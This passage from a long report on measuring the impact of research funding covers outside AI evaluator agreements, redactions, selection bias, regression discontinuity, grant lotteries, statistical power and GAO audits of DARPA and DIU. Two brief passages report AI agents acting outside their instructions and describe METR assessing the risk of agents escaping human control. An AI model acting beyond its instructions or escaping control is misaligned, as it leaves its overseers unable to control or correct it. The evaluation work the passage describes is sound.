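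| Redactions | Only in set categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | METR can't reveal what Anthropic redacted | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

These agreements are strong evidence of adoption, because the companies gave up some control over what the public hears. They also make some of the remaining limits visible. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain those limits publicly an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on any request for further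 access, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so later reviewers will be able to count the refusals.

The rule about internal models is a serious restriction. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish anything it finds there. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

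Greater access can also leave readers with less evidence to check. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier.

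Members of Parliament could not get the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White repeated METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee used a grantee's research to question a company, which is a real form of influence, but it had to take the most important parts of that research on trust.

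Trust in an outside evaluator depends partly on who pays for the work. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A foundation that pays for an evaluator can therefore make the evaluation somewhat more independent, even if the company would otherwise have given access to an evaluator it paid itself.

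### Why adoption can mislead

Governments and companies often adopt a measure for reasons unrelated to the evidence behind it. Сизов notes that since late August, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two and strengthened calls for independent checks. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed an accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on 12 September and matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

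Party politics affects policy citations too. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) found that US congressional committees cite more research when Democrats control them. Citations to a funder's research may therefore drop after an election even if the research is just as good as before.

Several groups can also claim the same success. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) appeared on 29 September, so it can't have caused pledges that Anthropic and Altman had made at least two weeks earlier, although Apollo may have made the same argument to them in private. Apollo's post also links to a January 2024 paper and a January 2025 METR post that had both already called for testing before a model is finished. Either could have contributed to the pledges, and so could the White House and the journalists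 who reported the incidents. Publication dates can rule out a claimed cause, but here they leave several possible ones, and a funder of any of them could list the agreements in its annual report.

Governments and companies may adopt a safety measure that doesn't work. Outside testers used to examine mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. In 2024, a funder could fairly have counted such testing by its grantees as a success. By 2026, Apollo, one of the main testing groups, was telling companies that pre-release testing wasn't enough. Apollo argues that these tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, because that incident arose much earlier in development.

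Some adopted policies may do harm. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often could not tell whether reaching a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It illustrated the problem with a $1 million grant that has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20. Suppose the benefit and the harm both come from a government adopting the grantee's proposal. A funder that counts adoptions would record a success 60 percent of the time, even though a third of those adoptions would do harm.

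## Separating what the money caused from what would have happened anyway

Some of a grantee's papers, jobs and policy citations would have come without the grant. The obvious way to estimate how many is to look at people who didn't get the money. Most of the good evidence comes from medical research, where funders have made thousands of similar grants and kept records of the applicants they rejected.

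### Why funded researchers look better

Funders try to pick people who will succeed. If they are any good at it, their grantees will do better than rejected applicants even when the money makes no difference. This is called selection bias.

Suppose 100 people apply to a foundation. Sixty are strong applicants, each with a 70 percent chance of publishing within two years without a grant, and 40 are weaker, with a 20 percent chance. The foundation makes 40 grants, 36 to strong applicants and 4 to weaker ones, and the grants have no effect. On average, 26 of the 40 grantees will publish, or 65 percent, against 24 of the 60 rejected applicants, or 40 percent. Simply comparing the two rates would make it look as if the grants raised the chance of publishing by 25 percentage points, when the whole gap comes from which applicants the foundation chose.

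Selection can also hide a real effect. Some safety funders look for people who can't get money elsewhere, so the applicants they turn down may include strong researchers who already have other support.

Comparing grantees with their own past is no better. Umar and Hassan (2022), in *Assessment of Sustainable Funding Impact by Exploiting Research Performance Indicators*, measured the change in average publications among 23 researchers after they received grants from a Pakistani technology fund. But the researchers were also getting more experienced, and Pakistan's research output was growing quickly, so they might have published more without the grants.

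A stronger design compares the change among winners with the change among rejected applicants, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* did this for Russian grants in medicine and found no extra increase among the winners. Combining the Russian data with similar studies from four other countries showed a small effect, but the author attributed it to young scientists who already published often and were publishing more as their careers matured. Comparing changes fails when the two groups' output was already growing at different rates.

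Researchers can also match each grantee with a similar person who didn't get the grant, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso did for Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). Matching works only on recorded traits. Safety funders often choose people because of a reference or an impression from a call, and outsiders can't match on either.

### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

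Regression discontinuity gets around this by comparing applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. If a funder scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that score 70 or more, an applicant with 71 is probably not much better than one with 69, but only the first gets the money.

Luck plays a large part in which grant applications get funded. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, which found that 59 percent would sometimes have missed out on funding if other reviewers had scored them. It also describes how the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used extra US stimulus money to fund 165 grants below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the cutoff.

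Scores still carry some information. In Wang's own data, on papers that an AI conference rejected, those with higher average scores later collected more citations. The method therefore has to allow for the score itself:

**result = baseline + effect of funding × funded + slope × (score − cutoff) + chance**

In symbols:

**Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + ε**

Here *Y* is the result, such as whether the applicant published, and *D* is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for the rest. *S* is the applicant's score and *c* is the cutoff. The slope *β* is how much the result improves with each extra point of score, *α* is the expected result for an unfunded applicant at the cutoff, and *ε* covers everything else. The reviewer wants to estimate *τ*, the jump at the cutoff that the slope doesn't account for.

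Suppose 60 percent of funded applicants within ten points of the cutoff publish, compared with 44 percent of rejected applicants in the same range. The funded applicants' average score is 75 and the rejected applicants' is 65, and each additional point of score is associated with a chance of publishing that is one percentage point higher. The difference in scores then accounts for 10 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, so the estimated effect of funding is 6 percentage points.

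Real funders don't always follow their scores. Staff may fund a proposal below the cutoff or turn down one above it, perhaps for good reasons that also affect how well the project goes. Economists handle this with a "fuzzy" version of the method, which uses only the part of the funding decision that the cutoff explains:

**effect of funding = jump in the result at the cutoff ÷ jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff**

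If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of funding from 15 to 85 percent and the chance of publishing by 14 percentage points, then funding raises the chance of publishing by 14 ÷ 0.7, or 20 percentage points.

This method fails if anyone can raise a favored applicant's score to just above the cutoff. Researchers check for that by looking for unusually many scores immediately above it. The method also needs a cutoff, and a small team that discusses proposals until it agrees doesn't have one. Even a perfect estimate applies only to borderline applicants, so a funder that expects most of its value to come from a few outstanding people will learn very little about them this way.

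### Near misses at the NIH

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren applied the method to successful and unsuccessful applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent.

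Jacob and Lefgren measured the difference between an NIH grant and whatever the applicant got instead, so $1.7 million isn't the cost of a paper. Many unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere, and Jacob and Lefgren warned that they couldn't observe all of it, so their estimate understates the effect of having funding at all. The estimate is close to what the NIH would want to know about its own influence on these applicants, but it leaves out what the other funders would otherwise have done with their money.

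*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists over a longer period. Using R01 applications from 1990 to 2005, it compared 623 near misses, whose scores fell within five points below the cutoff, with 561 near winners, whose scores fell within five points above it. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and team size. Scores also did not cluster significantly just above the cutoff.

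Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, the near misses did better than the near winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years, but in the first five years 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5 percent for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the near winners' papers.

In the regression discontinuity estimates, a near miss also raised the chance of a hit by 6.1 percentage points over ten years and added 9.67 citations per paper. The p-values were 0.041 and 0.046, just below the usual limit of 0.05, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

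The near misses may have done well partly because they lost less than it seems. An R01 was worth $1.3 million over five years on average, but the near misses who stayed active received only $0.27 million less from the NIH over those years than the near winners. The gap disappeared in the following five years. Many of the near misses must have won another grant soon afterwards, so this mostly compares people who got money immediately with people who got it a little later.

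Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. If the less promising scientists left, the near misses who remained would look better even though nobody had improved. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed near winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, which made the remaining near winners look as strong as possible, but the near misses still performed better.

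Wang and colleagues checked whether near misses had switched topics, moved institutions or found better collaborators, but none of these explained the gap. They therefore think that failure itself may have taught people something or made them work harder, though this is a guess based on ruling out those other explanations.

The near misses' higher hit rate doesn't show that turning people down is good for research. Suppose that 80 of every 100 near winners stay active but only 67 of every 100 near misses, and that each of them writes 20 papers. At the hit rates above, the near winners produce about 213 hit papers and the near misses about 216, so the higher hit rate only roughly makes up for the people who left. For a safety funder whose main aim is to bring people into the field, losing an extra one in eight might matter more than the citations. Counting only the alumni who are easy to find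 creates the same problem, because it can leave out those who quit.

### Drawing lots

Lotteries deal with selection bias more simply, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. Funders usually have reviewers remove the weak proposals, then draw at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty (2025)* lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, Science Foundation Ireland, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have done this. Most adopted lotteries to save time or reduce bias, but a lottery also creates a comparison group for judging what the funding caused.

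New Zealand's lottery, which began in 2013, led to the first randomized trial of medical research funding. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers, all of whom had reached the draw, for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a third fewer papers to 39 percent more, a range that includes the 7 percent gain Jacob and Lefgren found. For citations the ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. Philip Clarke, who worked on the trial, called the results inconclusive but the study an important proof of concept, according to HERC, Oxford's health economics research center.

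Britain has a much larger lottery. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that around 60 percent of applicants reach the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If 60 percent of 1,200 applicants entered the draw, there were about 476 unsuccessful entrants to compare with the 244 winners. With groups of that size, a reviewer could distinguish a gap of about 8 percentage points in publication rates from chance. But the grants are worth at most £10,000, so their effect may be smaller than 8 points.

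The Academy has extended its lottery to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and the original three-year trial was too short to see what the research led to. Applications rose by about 70 percent after the lottery began, so a reviewer should compare winners with losers from the same draw, not with grantees from before 2022, who came from a different pool of applicants.

One objection to a lottery is that it can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. A funder can reduce that risk by funding the obvious best proposals directly and drawing lots only among those its reviewers can't confidently rank. If the reviewers' ranking of those remaining proposals is mostly random, drawing lots makes the selection very little worse.

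Comparing funded and rejected applicants is also harder in AI safety because the field is small. A rejected applicant may join a funded applicant's team, use their software or get the same amount from another foundation a month later. Each of these improves the rejected applicants' results, so the comparison understates the grant's effect.

### Why agencies rarely run trials

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, argue that randomized trials could improve grant programs and make it easier to justify expanding them. Few US agencies have run such trials. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) records a workshop where officials and outside experts explained why.

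Sometimes an agency changes too many things at once. Jon Lorsch of the NIH described a program that gives each investigator one five-year grant, doesn't ask for specific goals, and renews over 80 percent of grants. Its investigators were doing slightly better on field-normalized citations than matched investigators with ordinary grants. But nobody can say which change helped, or whether the program simply attracted different people.

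Results also take years, and the staff who would run an experiment move on in the meantime. Adam Russell, who had worked at IARPA and DARPA, said program managers at such agencies change constantly. These agencies also value what he called "organizational amnesia", a willingness to retry ideas that failed before, which makes it harder to study past programs. Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation said his agency wanted to experiment without disrupting a review system that worked well.

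Other speakers pointed to money and motivation. Jordan Dworkin, then at the Federation of American Scientists, described a serious lack of support from scientific leaders, who have usually done well under the existing rules. Diana Epstein of the White House budget office noted that Congress had ordered agencies to evaluate their programs without giving them new money for it, and that staff may fear cuts if the results are poor. The National Academies workshop also covered a case where experiments worked. The US tax agency sent simplified letters to a random group of people who hadn't claimed a benefit. It had results within a year, faster than a research funder can expect, and changed its letters for the next tax season.

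Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, promised that NSF would experiment with "golden tickets", which let one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. According to NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*, a new office will study how the agency funds research and publish its experiments and findings. Zhang (2026) reported in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* that some researchers doubt the office will be independent of politics.

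A trial of golden tickets would compare two ways of choosing projects, all of which then get money. It could show which way picks better projects, but not what effect the money had on them. To learn that, NSF would also have to follow the applicants it turned down.

### Forecasts made before the grant

A grant like the $160 million for Resolution has no group of similar applicants to compare it with, so neither a cutoff nor a lottery helps much. A funder can still write down in advance what it expects to happen with and without its money. Russell told the workshop about a similar IARPA pilot, in which reviewers gave the probability that a proposed project would succeed instead of just calling it strong. He said people disliked being so exact, but their numbers showed how much they disagreed.

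In 2026, a company ran its AI forecasting tool on 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors on 31 July. For each proposal, the tool searched the web and, without a human panel, estimated the chance of a specific result by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or the full amount. The company chose results that require a named outsider to take an action that demands commitment and appears in public records. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the result was 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States backing its campaign statements. The tool put the chance at 39 percent with no grant, 54 percent with $250,000 and 70 percent with $1 million.

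| Proposal | Full amount | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Full grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1M | 250 parliamentarians back its statements | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| Transluce | $1.96M | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% | 10 points |
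| Timaeus | $589,000 | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

"No grant" means that this donor gives nothing, though other donors may still fund the project. That is the right counterfactual for a donor, but the differences are hard to compare across projects. Transluce and AI Safety Camp both gain 10 points, but the camp asks for about a fortieth of the money, and its outcome may be worth much less. Tarbell's outcome was already likely, so a grant could not raise its chances much. A harder target, such as ten citations, might have produced a larger difference.

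The company tried to keep selection bias out of its tool's forecasts. A forecaster asked how likely a project is to succeed if a donor funds it may raise the estimate, reasoning that the donor must have had good grounds for choosing it. The tool was supposed to consider only what the money would change, but outsiders can't check whether it did, and the company had a commercial interest in the exercise. The tool also never contacted the applicants, who know their own budgets best.

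Even an honest forecaster can only report a belief. ControlAI will either get the $1 million from this donor or not, so at most one of the two forecasts can be checked against the outcome, and the 31-point difference between them can never be observed. If ControlAI gets the money and reaches 250 parliamentarians, that result would fit a forecast of 70 percent, but it would also fit a forecast of 39 percent reasonably well.

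With many forecasts, a reviewer can check whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. That doesn't test the predicted difference funding makes, because donors will probably fund the more promising proposals, which would have done better anyway. A reviewer could compare the average predicted difference with a real one only if donors chose at random which proposals to fund.

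### What a safety funder could detect

Suppose a safety funder has 40 applicants just above its cutoff and 40 just below, and about half of them publish within two years. Chance alone will usually produce some gap between the groups. If *p* is the share who publish and *n* is the number of applicants on each side, a gap has to be larger than this before a reviewer can reasonably rule out chance:

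**smallest gap = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Suppose a funder compares 40 grant winners with 40 losing applicants, and about half of all the applicants publish. To meet the usual statistical standard, the gap between the two groups' publication rates would have to be at least about 22 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.22). A grant with no effect would produce a larger gap only about one time in 20. If 60 percent of winners and 45 percent of losers published, the funder couldn't tell from that 15-point gap whether its money had helped.

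If the true effect were 22 points, the funder would miss it about half the time, because chance would push the observed gap below the detection limit. The effect would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 31 points, for the funder to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

| Applicants on each side | Smallest gap distinguishable from chance | True effect with an 80% chance of detection |
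|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 40 | 22 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

These figures apply to a lottery. Regression discontinuity needs more applicants, because the reviewer has to estimate the slope as well as the jump at the cutoff, and the two are easy to confuse. If applicants' scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, allowing for a straight-line slope doubles every gap in the table. With forty applicants on each side, the reviewer could then detect only a gap of about 44 points or more, such as a rise from 28 to 72 percent.

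Very few grants could have an effect that big. Even if a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 had been just above a cutoff, and an equal number of rejected applicants just below it, the smallest detectable gap between the two groups would have been about 15 points, or 31 after allowing for the slope. To detect smaller effects, several funders could pool their results, or one funder could combine many rounds. Data on each applicant's earlier publications would also help, because they explain some of the differences that otherwise look like chance.

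The 18 forecasts would be even harder to test. On average, the tool predicted that a full grant would raise the probability of the chosen outcome by 14 percentage points. If donors funded nine of the proposals at random, only a gap of at least about 46 points between the funded and unfunded proposals would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 14-point gap reliably would take about 200 proposals in each group.

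A gap below the limit means that the study was too small to show whether the grants worked, as in New Zealand. A funder should do this calculation before paying for an evaluation, and if the answer is 44 points, it should probably spend the money on something else.

### The records a funder would have to release

Public grant databases list winners, so outsiders can't use any of these methods on their own. They would need the following from the funder:

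| Record | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|
| Every applicant's score, and the cutoff for each round | Find the people just above and below it |
| Each reviewer's separate score | Estimate how much luck affected the ranking |
| Decisions, amounts and any exceptions to the scores | Allow for cases where funding didn't follow the cutoff |
| Everyone who entered a lottery, and who won | Compare winners and losers from the same draw |
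| Applicants' publications and jobs before they applied | Check that the two groups started out alike |
| Applicants' other funding, before and after | Tell "no grant" from "a grant from someone else" |
| Later work of all applicants, including those who left the field | Avoid counting only the survivors |
| Dated forecasts and the results the funder planned to measure | See whether the funder changed its definition of success later |

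Funders rarely release individual reviewers' votes on unfunded applications. Wang could obtain only one such dataset, which covered 239 proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation and had no information about what became of them.

Privacy is an obstacle to publishing application records. Rejected applicants may not want future employers to see their scores, and in a field as small as AI safety, a project summary can identify someone even without a name. A funder could instead share the records with outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement that lets them publish only totals. A lottery or cutoff will only be useful later if the funder also plans for it before the round opens. The funder could add one question to the application form, asking every applicant for permission to follow their work for five years whether or not they get funded.

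## How DARPA programs have been evaluated

The US defense research agency DARPA has funded risky research since the late 1950s, so its record is much longer than any AI safety funder's. Outside contractors do all of the research. According to *The DARPA Model*, program managers serve for three to five years, gather ideas from researchers, decide what to fund, and readily end projects that perform badly. A typical program also lasts three to five years, and DARPA's leaders check its technical progress at milestone reviews.

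When a program ends, DARPA records whether it has transitioned, meaning that its results have passed to an organization that will use or develop them. DARPA can count a program as transitioned if another organization takes it on for further development, even if the military never uses the result. The Defense Department has no standard definition of transition, so each of its agencies can choose its own.

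### The 2015 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's programs make a transition. Its report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had had some success, but that it defined and recorded transitions too inconsistently for GAO to give a reliable rate.

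One disputed case was a program to stop algae and barnacles from growing on ships. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA called it a transition because the work had gone on to "follow-on development". GAO called it a failure to transition because the program's funding had ended. Handover and continued funding are both reasonable measures, but a transition rate that mixes them means very little.

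Nextgov's headline about the GAO audit said that too many DARPA projects fail to progress, but GAO had just explained that it couldn't say how many fail.

The 150 programs also leave out those that DARPA ended early. Suppose an agency starts 200 programs, stops 50, and 75 of the remaining 150 make a transition. Its transition rate is 50 percent for completed programs but 37.5 percent for all programs started. An agency that quickly stops weak projects will look better on the first measure, and probably should, since it saved money. But that rate can't be fairly compared with the rate of a funder that counts every program it started.

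To learn why some programs succeed, GAO studied a random sample of 10. Ten programs are far too few to estimate a rate. If five of them had made a transition, the true share for all 150 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Instead, GAO used the sample to identify four factors that contributed to success:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest
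- active collaboration with the organizations that might take the technology on
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered demand and DARPA's sustained interest the most important factors, and both were generally visible when a program started. Outsiders can therefore look in a grant announcement for a customer who wants the work, long before there are results. The evidence is weak, though, because the auditors already knew how the ten programs had ended, and it is easy to find reasons that seem to explain a known outcome.

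Demand is also an unreliable sign that DARPA's money made a difference. If the Navy badly wants a coating that keeps barnacles off its ships, it may pay for one even if DARPA doesn't. A program manager who wants a high transition rate has reason to choose projects with eager customers, which may be the ones that need DARPA least.

GAO criticized DARPA for treating transition as a secondary priority. DARPA's leaders left transition mostly to program managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly check their transition plans during reviews. GAO made three recommendations and eventually closed all of them as not implemented.

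| GAO's recommendation | The Defense Department's answer |
|---|---|
| Assess each program's transition strategy at its milestone reviews | DARPA's director already discusses transition throughout a program |
| Require and offer more transition training for program managers | Training tailored to each program works better |
| Publish more technical data from completed programs | The department would not make DARPA use public catalogs |

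The department had partly agreed with the first two recommendations when the audit came out. In its reply, the official Stephen Welby called transition a "key focus" and said the department was "concerned with several findings that inaccurately characterize DARPA processes". He pointed out that in 2013 DARPA's director had told one of the agency's offices to help managers with transition. That office also recorded each program's final transition status. By June 2018, DARPA had moved the job of helping managers to the director's staff, but it told GAO it planned nothing further in response to the recommendations.

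DARPA has a fair argument for caring less about transition than other agencies do. Its main job is to create radically new technology, and a manager who needs a customer within five years may avoid the strangest ideas. But DARPA can accept a low transition rate for this reason and still keep consistent records of it.

Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, an older study, avoided the problem of defining a handover by counting only products in use. It found that DARPA had put more than 120 products or technologies into fielded systems over forty years, about three a year, rising to about five a year in the last decade of that period. The study called this performance excellent, but that depends on how many programs DARPA ran and what they cost. As a rough comparison, the 150 programs in GAO's audit come to 30 a year. If DARPA had finished programs at that rate in the decade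 when it fielded five products a year, that would be one product for every six programs. The study's count may be too low, because it also mentions that people neglect to credit DARPA as a sponsor.

### What happens after the handover

GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013), published two years before the DARPA audit, examined 20 Pentagon programs outside DARPA whose purpose is to move technology from research to military users. These programs mostly work with technology that is already fairly mature, so they should have higher transition rates than DARPA. They reported an average rate of over 70 percent, with individual programs ranging from 56 to 86 percent. The programs calculated these figures themselves, for different periods, and GAO did not validate them.

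GAO then checked where the technology had gone. The programs reported 545 transitions in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. Of these, 348 were to acquisition programs, which develop and buy equipment for the military, and 76 were directly to troops in the field. The other 121, or 22 percent, were to organizations such as test centers, research groups and companies, often for further development.

Most of those 121 came from a few programs. SwampWorks, a Navy program for high-risk ideas, reported a transition rate of 75 percent, but 43 of its 56 transitions went to these other organizations and only 13 went to acquisition programs. If the 75 percent rate held for the same three years, SwampWorks completed about 75 projects, and 17 percent of them reached an acquisition program. SwampWorks told GAO that it counted a project as a success if it showed that a risky technology was feasible, so that others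 in the Navy's research system could develop it further. That is a success for a program with this mission, but a reader who sees "75 percent" will probably assume that three-quarters of the projects produced equipment the Navy now uses.

A program can look worse than similar ones because it defines success more strictly. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run a program to improve the manufacturing of military equipment. The Navy reported a success rate of 57 percent, compared with 79 percent for the Army and 70 to 80 percent for the Air Force. But the Navy counted a project as a success only when a manufacturer had put the result to use, and only some of the projects that reach a user or program office get that far. The Navy's program may therefore have been just as good as the other two.

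Most of the 20 programs stopped tracking a project when its funding ended or soon afterwards. The Navy was an exception. A review board tracked 155 products that the Navy's Future Naval Capabilities program had delivered to acquisition programs between 2006 and 2011, and found that 21 percent had reached the fleet, 35 percent were still with the acquisition programs and 44 percent had failed to deploy.

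Future Naval Capabilities had the highest reported transition rate in the audit, 86 percent. If that rate applied to the same years, and if projects and products are roughly the same thing, 100 of its projects would have ended up like this:

| What happened | Projects |
|---|---|
| No transition | 14 |
| Transition, but the technology was never deployed | 38 |
| Transition, still waiting | 30 |
| Transition, and the fleet uses it | 18 |

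The figure of 18 in 100 will rise as some of the waiting products reach the fleet. Among products with a known outcome, about a third had been deployed. If the waiting products are deployed at the same rate, the final figure would be about 28 in 100, which is a decent record for new technology but a third of the published rate.

Some technology is useful even if it is never deployed. The Navy's board checks whether later research used it, and GAO notes that it can still get the military a better price by adding competition. The manufacturing programs came closest to measuring final effects because they could estimate savings. The Navy credited one group of projects with saving more than $21 million on each Virginia-class submarine.

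GAO recommended that all the programs track whether their technology eventually helped anyone. The Defense Department agreed in principle but objected to the work involved. It said someone would have to follow each project for at least two to five years after the research ended, while program managers and contracting officers moved on to other jobs. It estimated each service or agency would need one full-time person to set up the process, and more people to follow individual projects.

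The 20 programs were spending about $2.6 billion a year, so a few salaries seem a small expense for finding out what that money had achieved. GAO also suggested cheaper options, such as following only a sample of projects or asking military users to report back. The department said it would continue to "anecdotally measure" results instead, and in 2018 GAO closed this recommendation as not implemented. The department carried out the audit's other recommendation, which was to look for ways to make wider use of tools such as written agreements between researchers and future users.

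The department seems to have taken tracking more seriously since then. For *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), GAO auditors met with a Transition Tracking Action Group in the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA. The group has a charter and an implementation plan, but outsiders cannot learn from either how many DARPA programs succeed.

### Two rates from the same records

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) pays companies to adapt commercial technology for the military and tries to get the military to buy it. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) reports that DIU made 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. Of these, 62 (14 percent) led to production contracts or awards, while DIU's own figure is 51 percent.

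The two figures differ because DIU counts projects, not agreements, and includes only projects with at least one completed prototype. One project often has several companies working on rival or complementary prototypes, so it can succeed even if most of its agreements don't lead to production. It is also fair to leave out unfinished prototypes, since they have not failed. But the 51 percent figure is easy to misread, because the summary of GAO's report describes it as the share of completed prototypes that went into production, while the main text gives it as a share of projects.

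Two projects that GAO examined show how much the success rate depends on whether one counts projects or prototypes. In a project on cyber threats, three of the four prototypes went into production. In another, two companies built small underwater vehicles for the Navy, and one of the two went into production. Counting by project gives two successes out of two, while counting by prototype gives four out of six.

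The result of an evaluation also depends on when it is done. The companies finished both underwater vehicles in 2019, but the Navy didn't award the production contract until 2023, so a review in 2022 would have recorded a failure.

DIU's measure has one clear advantage over DARPA's, because a production contract requires a customer to commit money. Customers also commit money at the prototype stage, where other parts of government supplied more than 90 percent of the roughly $1.7 billion spent. This is good evidence of demand, but it makes DIU's share of the credit harder to judge, since its partners were willing to fund most of the work. The prototypes may still have depended on DIU's staff finding companies that the military didn't know about. One partner told GAO that it would have struggled to choose an AI supplier without DIU's help.

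DIU also reported that the production deals were worth more than $5.5 billion. That figure is their combined ceiling, the most the government could spend under them, so its roughly three-to-one ratio to the $1.7 billion does not measure the return on each dollar.

GAO mainly criticized DIU for setting a target percentage for transitions in some years but not in others, which meant nobody could say whether its results were good enough. DIU officials told the auditors that a rate of about 50 percent reflected a reasonable amount of risk. That may be right, but the claim would be more convincing if DIU had made it before knowing its results. DIU did have a firm target of signing an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal. It missed the 90-day limit 85 percent of the time and took 172 days on average. Outsiders could judge this only because DIU had set a specific limit. DIU agreed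 with all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to set measurable goals.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, has reported a success rate of about 70 percent. That figure raises the same questions about what counts as a success and which programs are included in the total.

### Explainable AI

Transition rates measure every program the same way, so they don't show what the researchers learned. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, is a good case to examine because its subject is close to AI safety and one of its teams published a frank account of its work.

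Modern AI systems make decisions through millions of small calculations that nobody can follow. DARPA wanted methods that would explain these decisions without making the systems perform worse. The explanations had to help the people who use a system as well as the engineers who build it, so the program required studies with human participants. This was a stricter test than asking whether an explanation looked sensible to its authors.

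*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's work with an AI agent that had learned to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The team wanted to explain its moves by changing one thing at a time, to see, for example, whether an agent that turned west would still have done so if the enemy had not been there.

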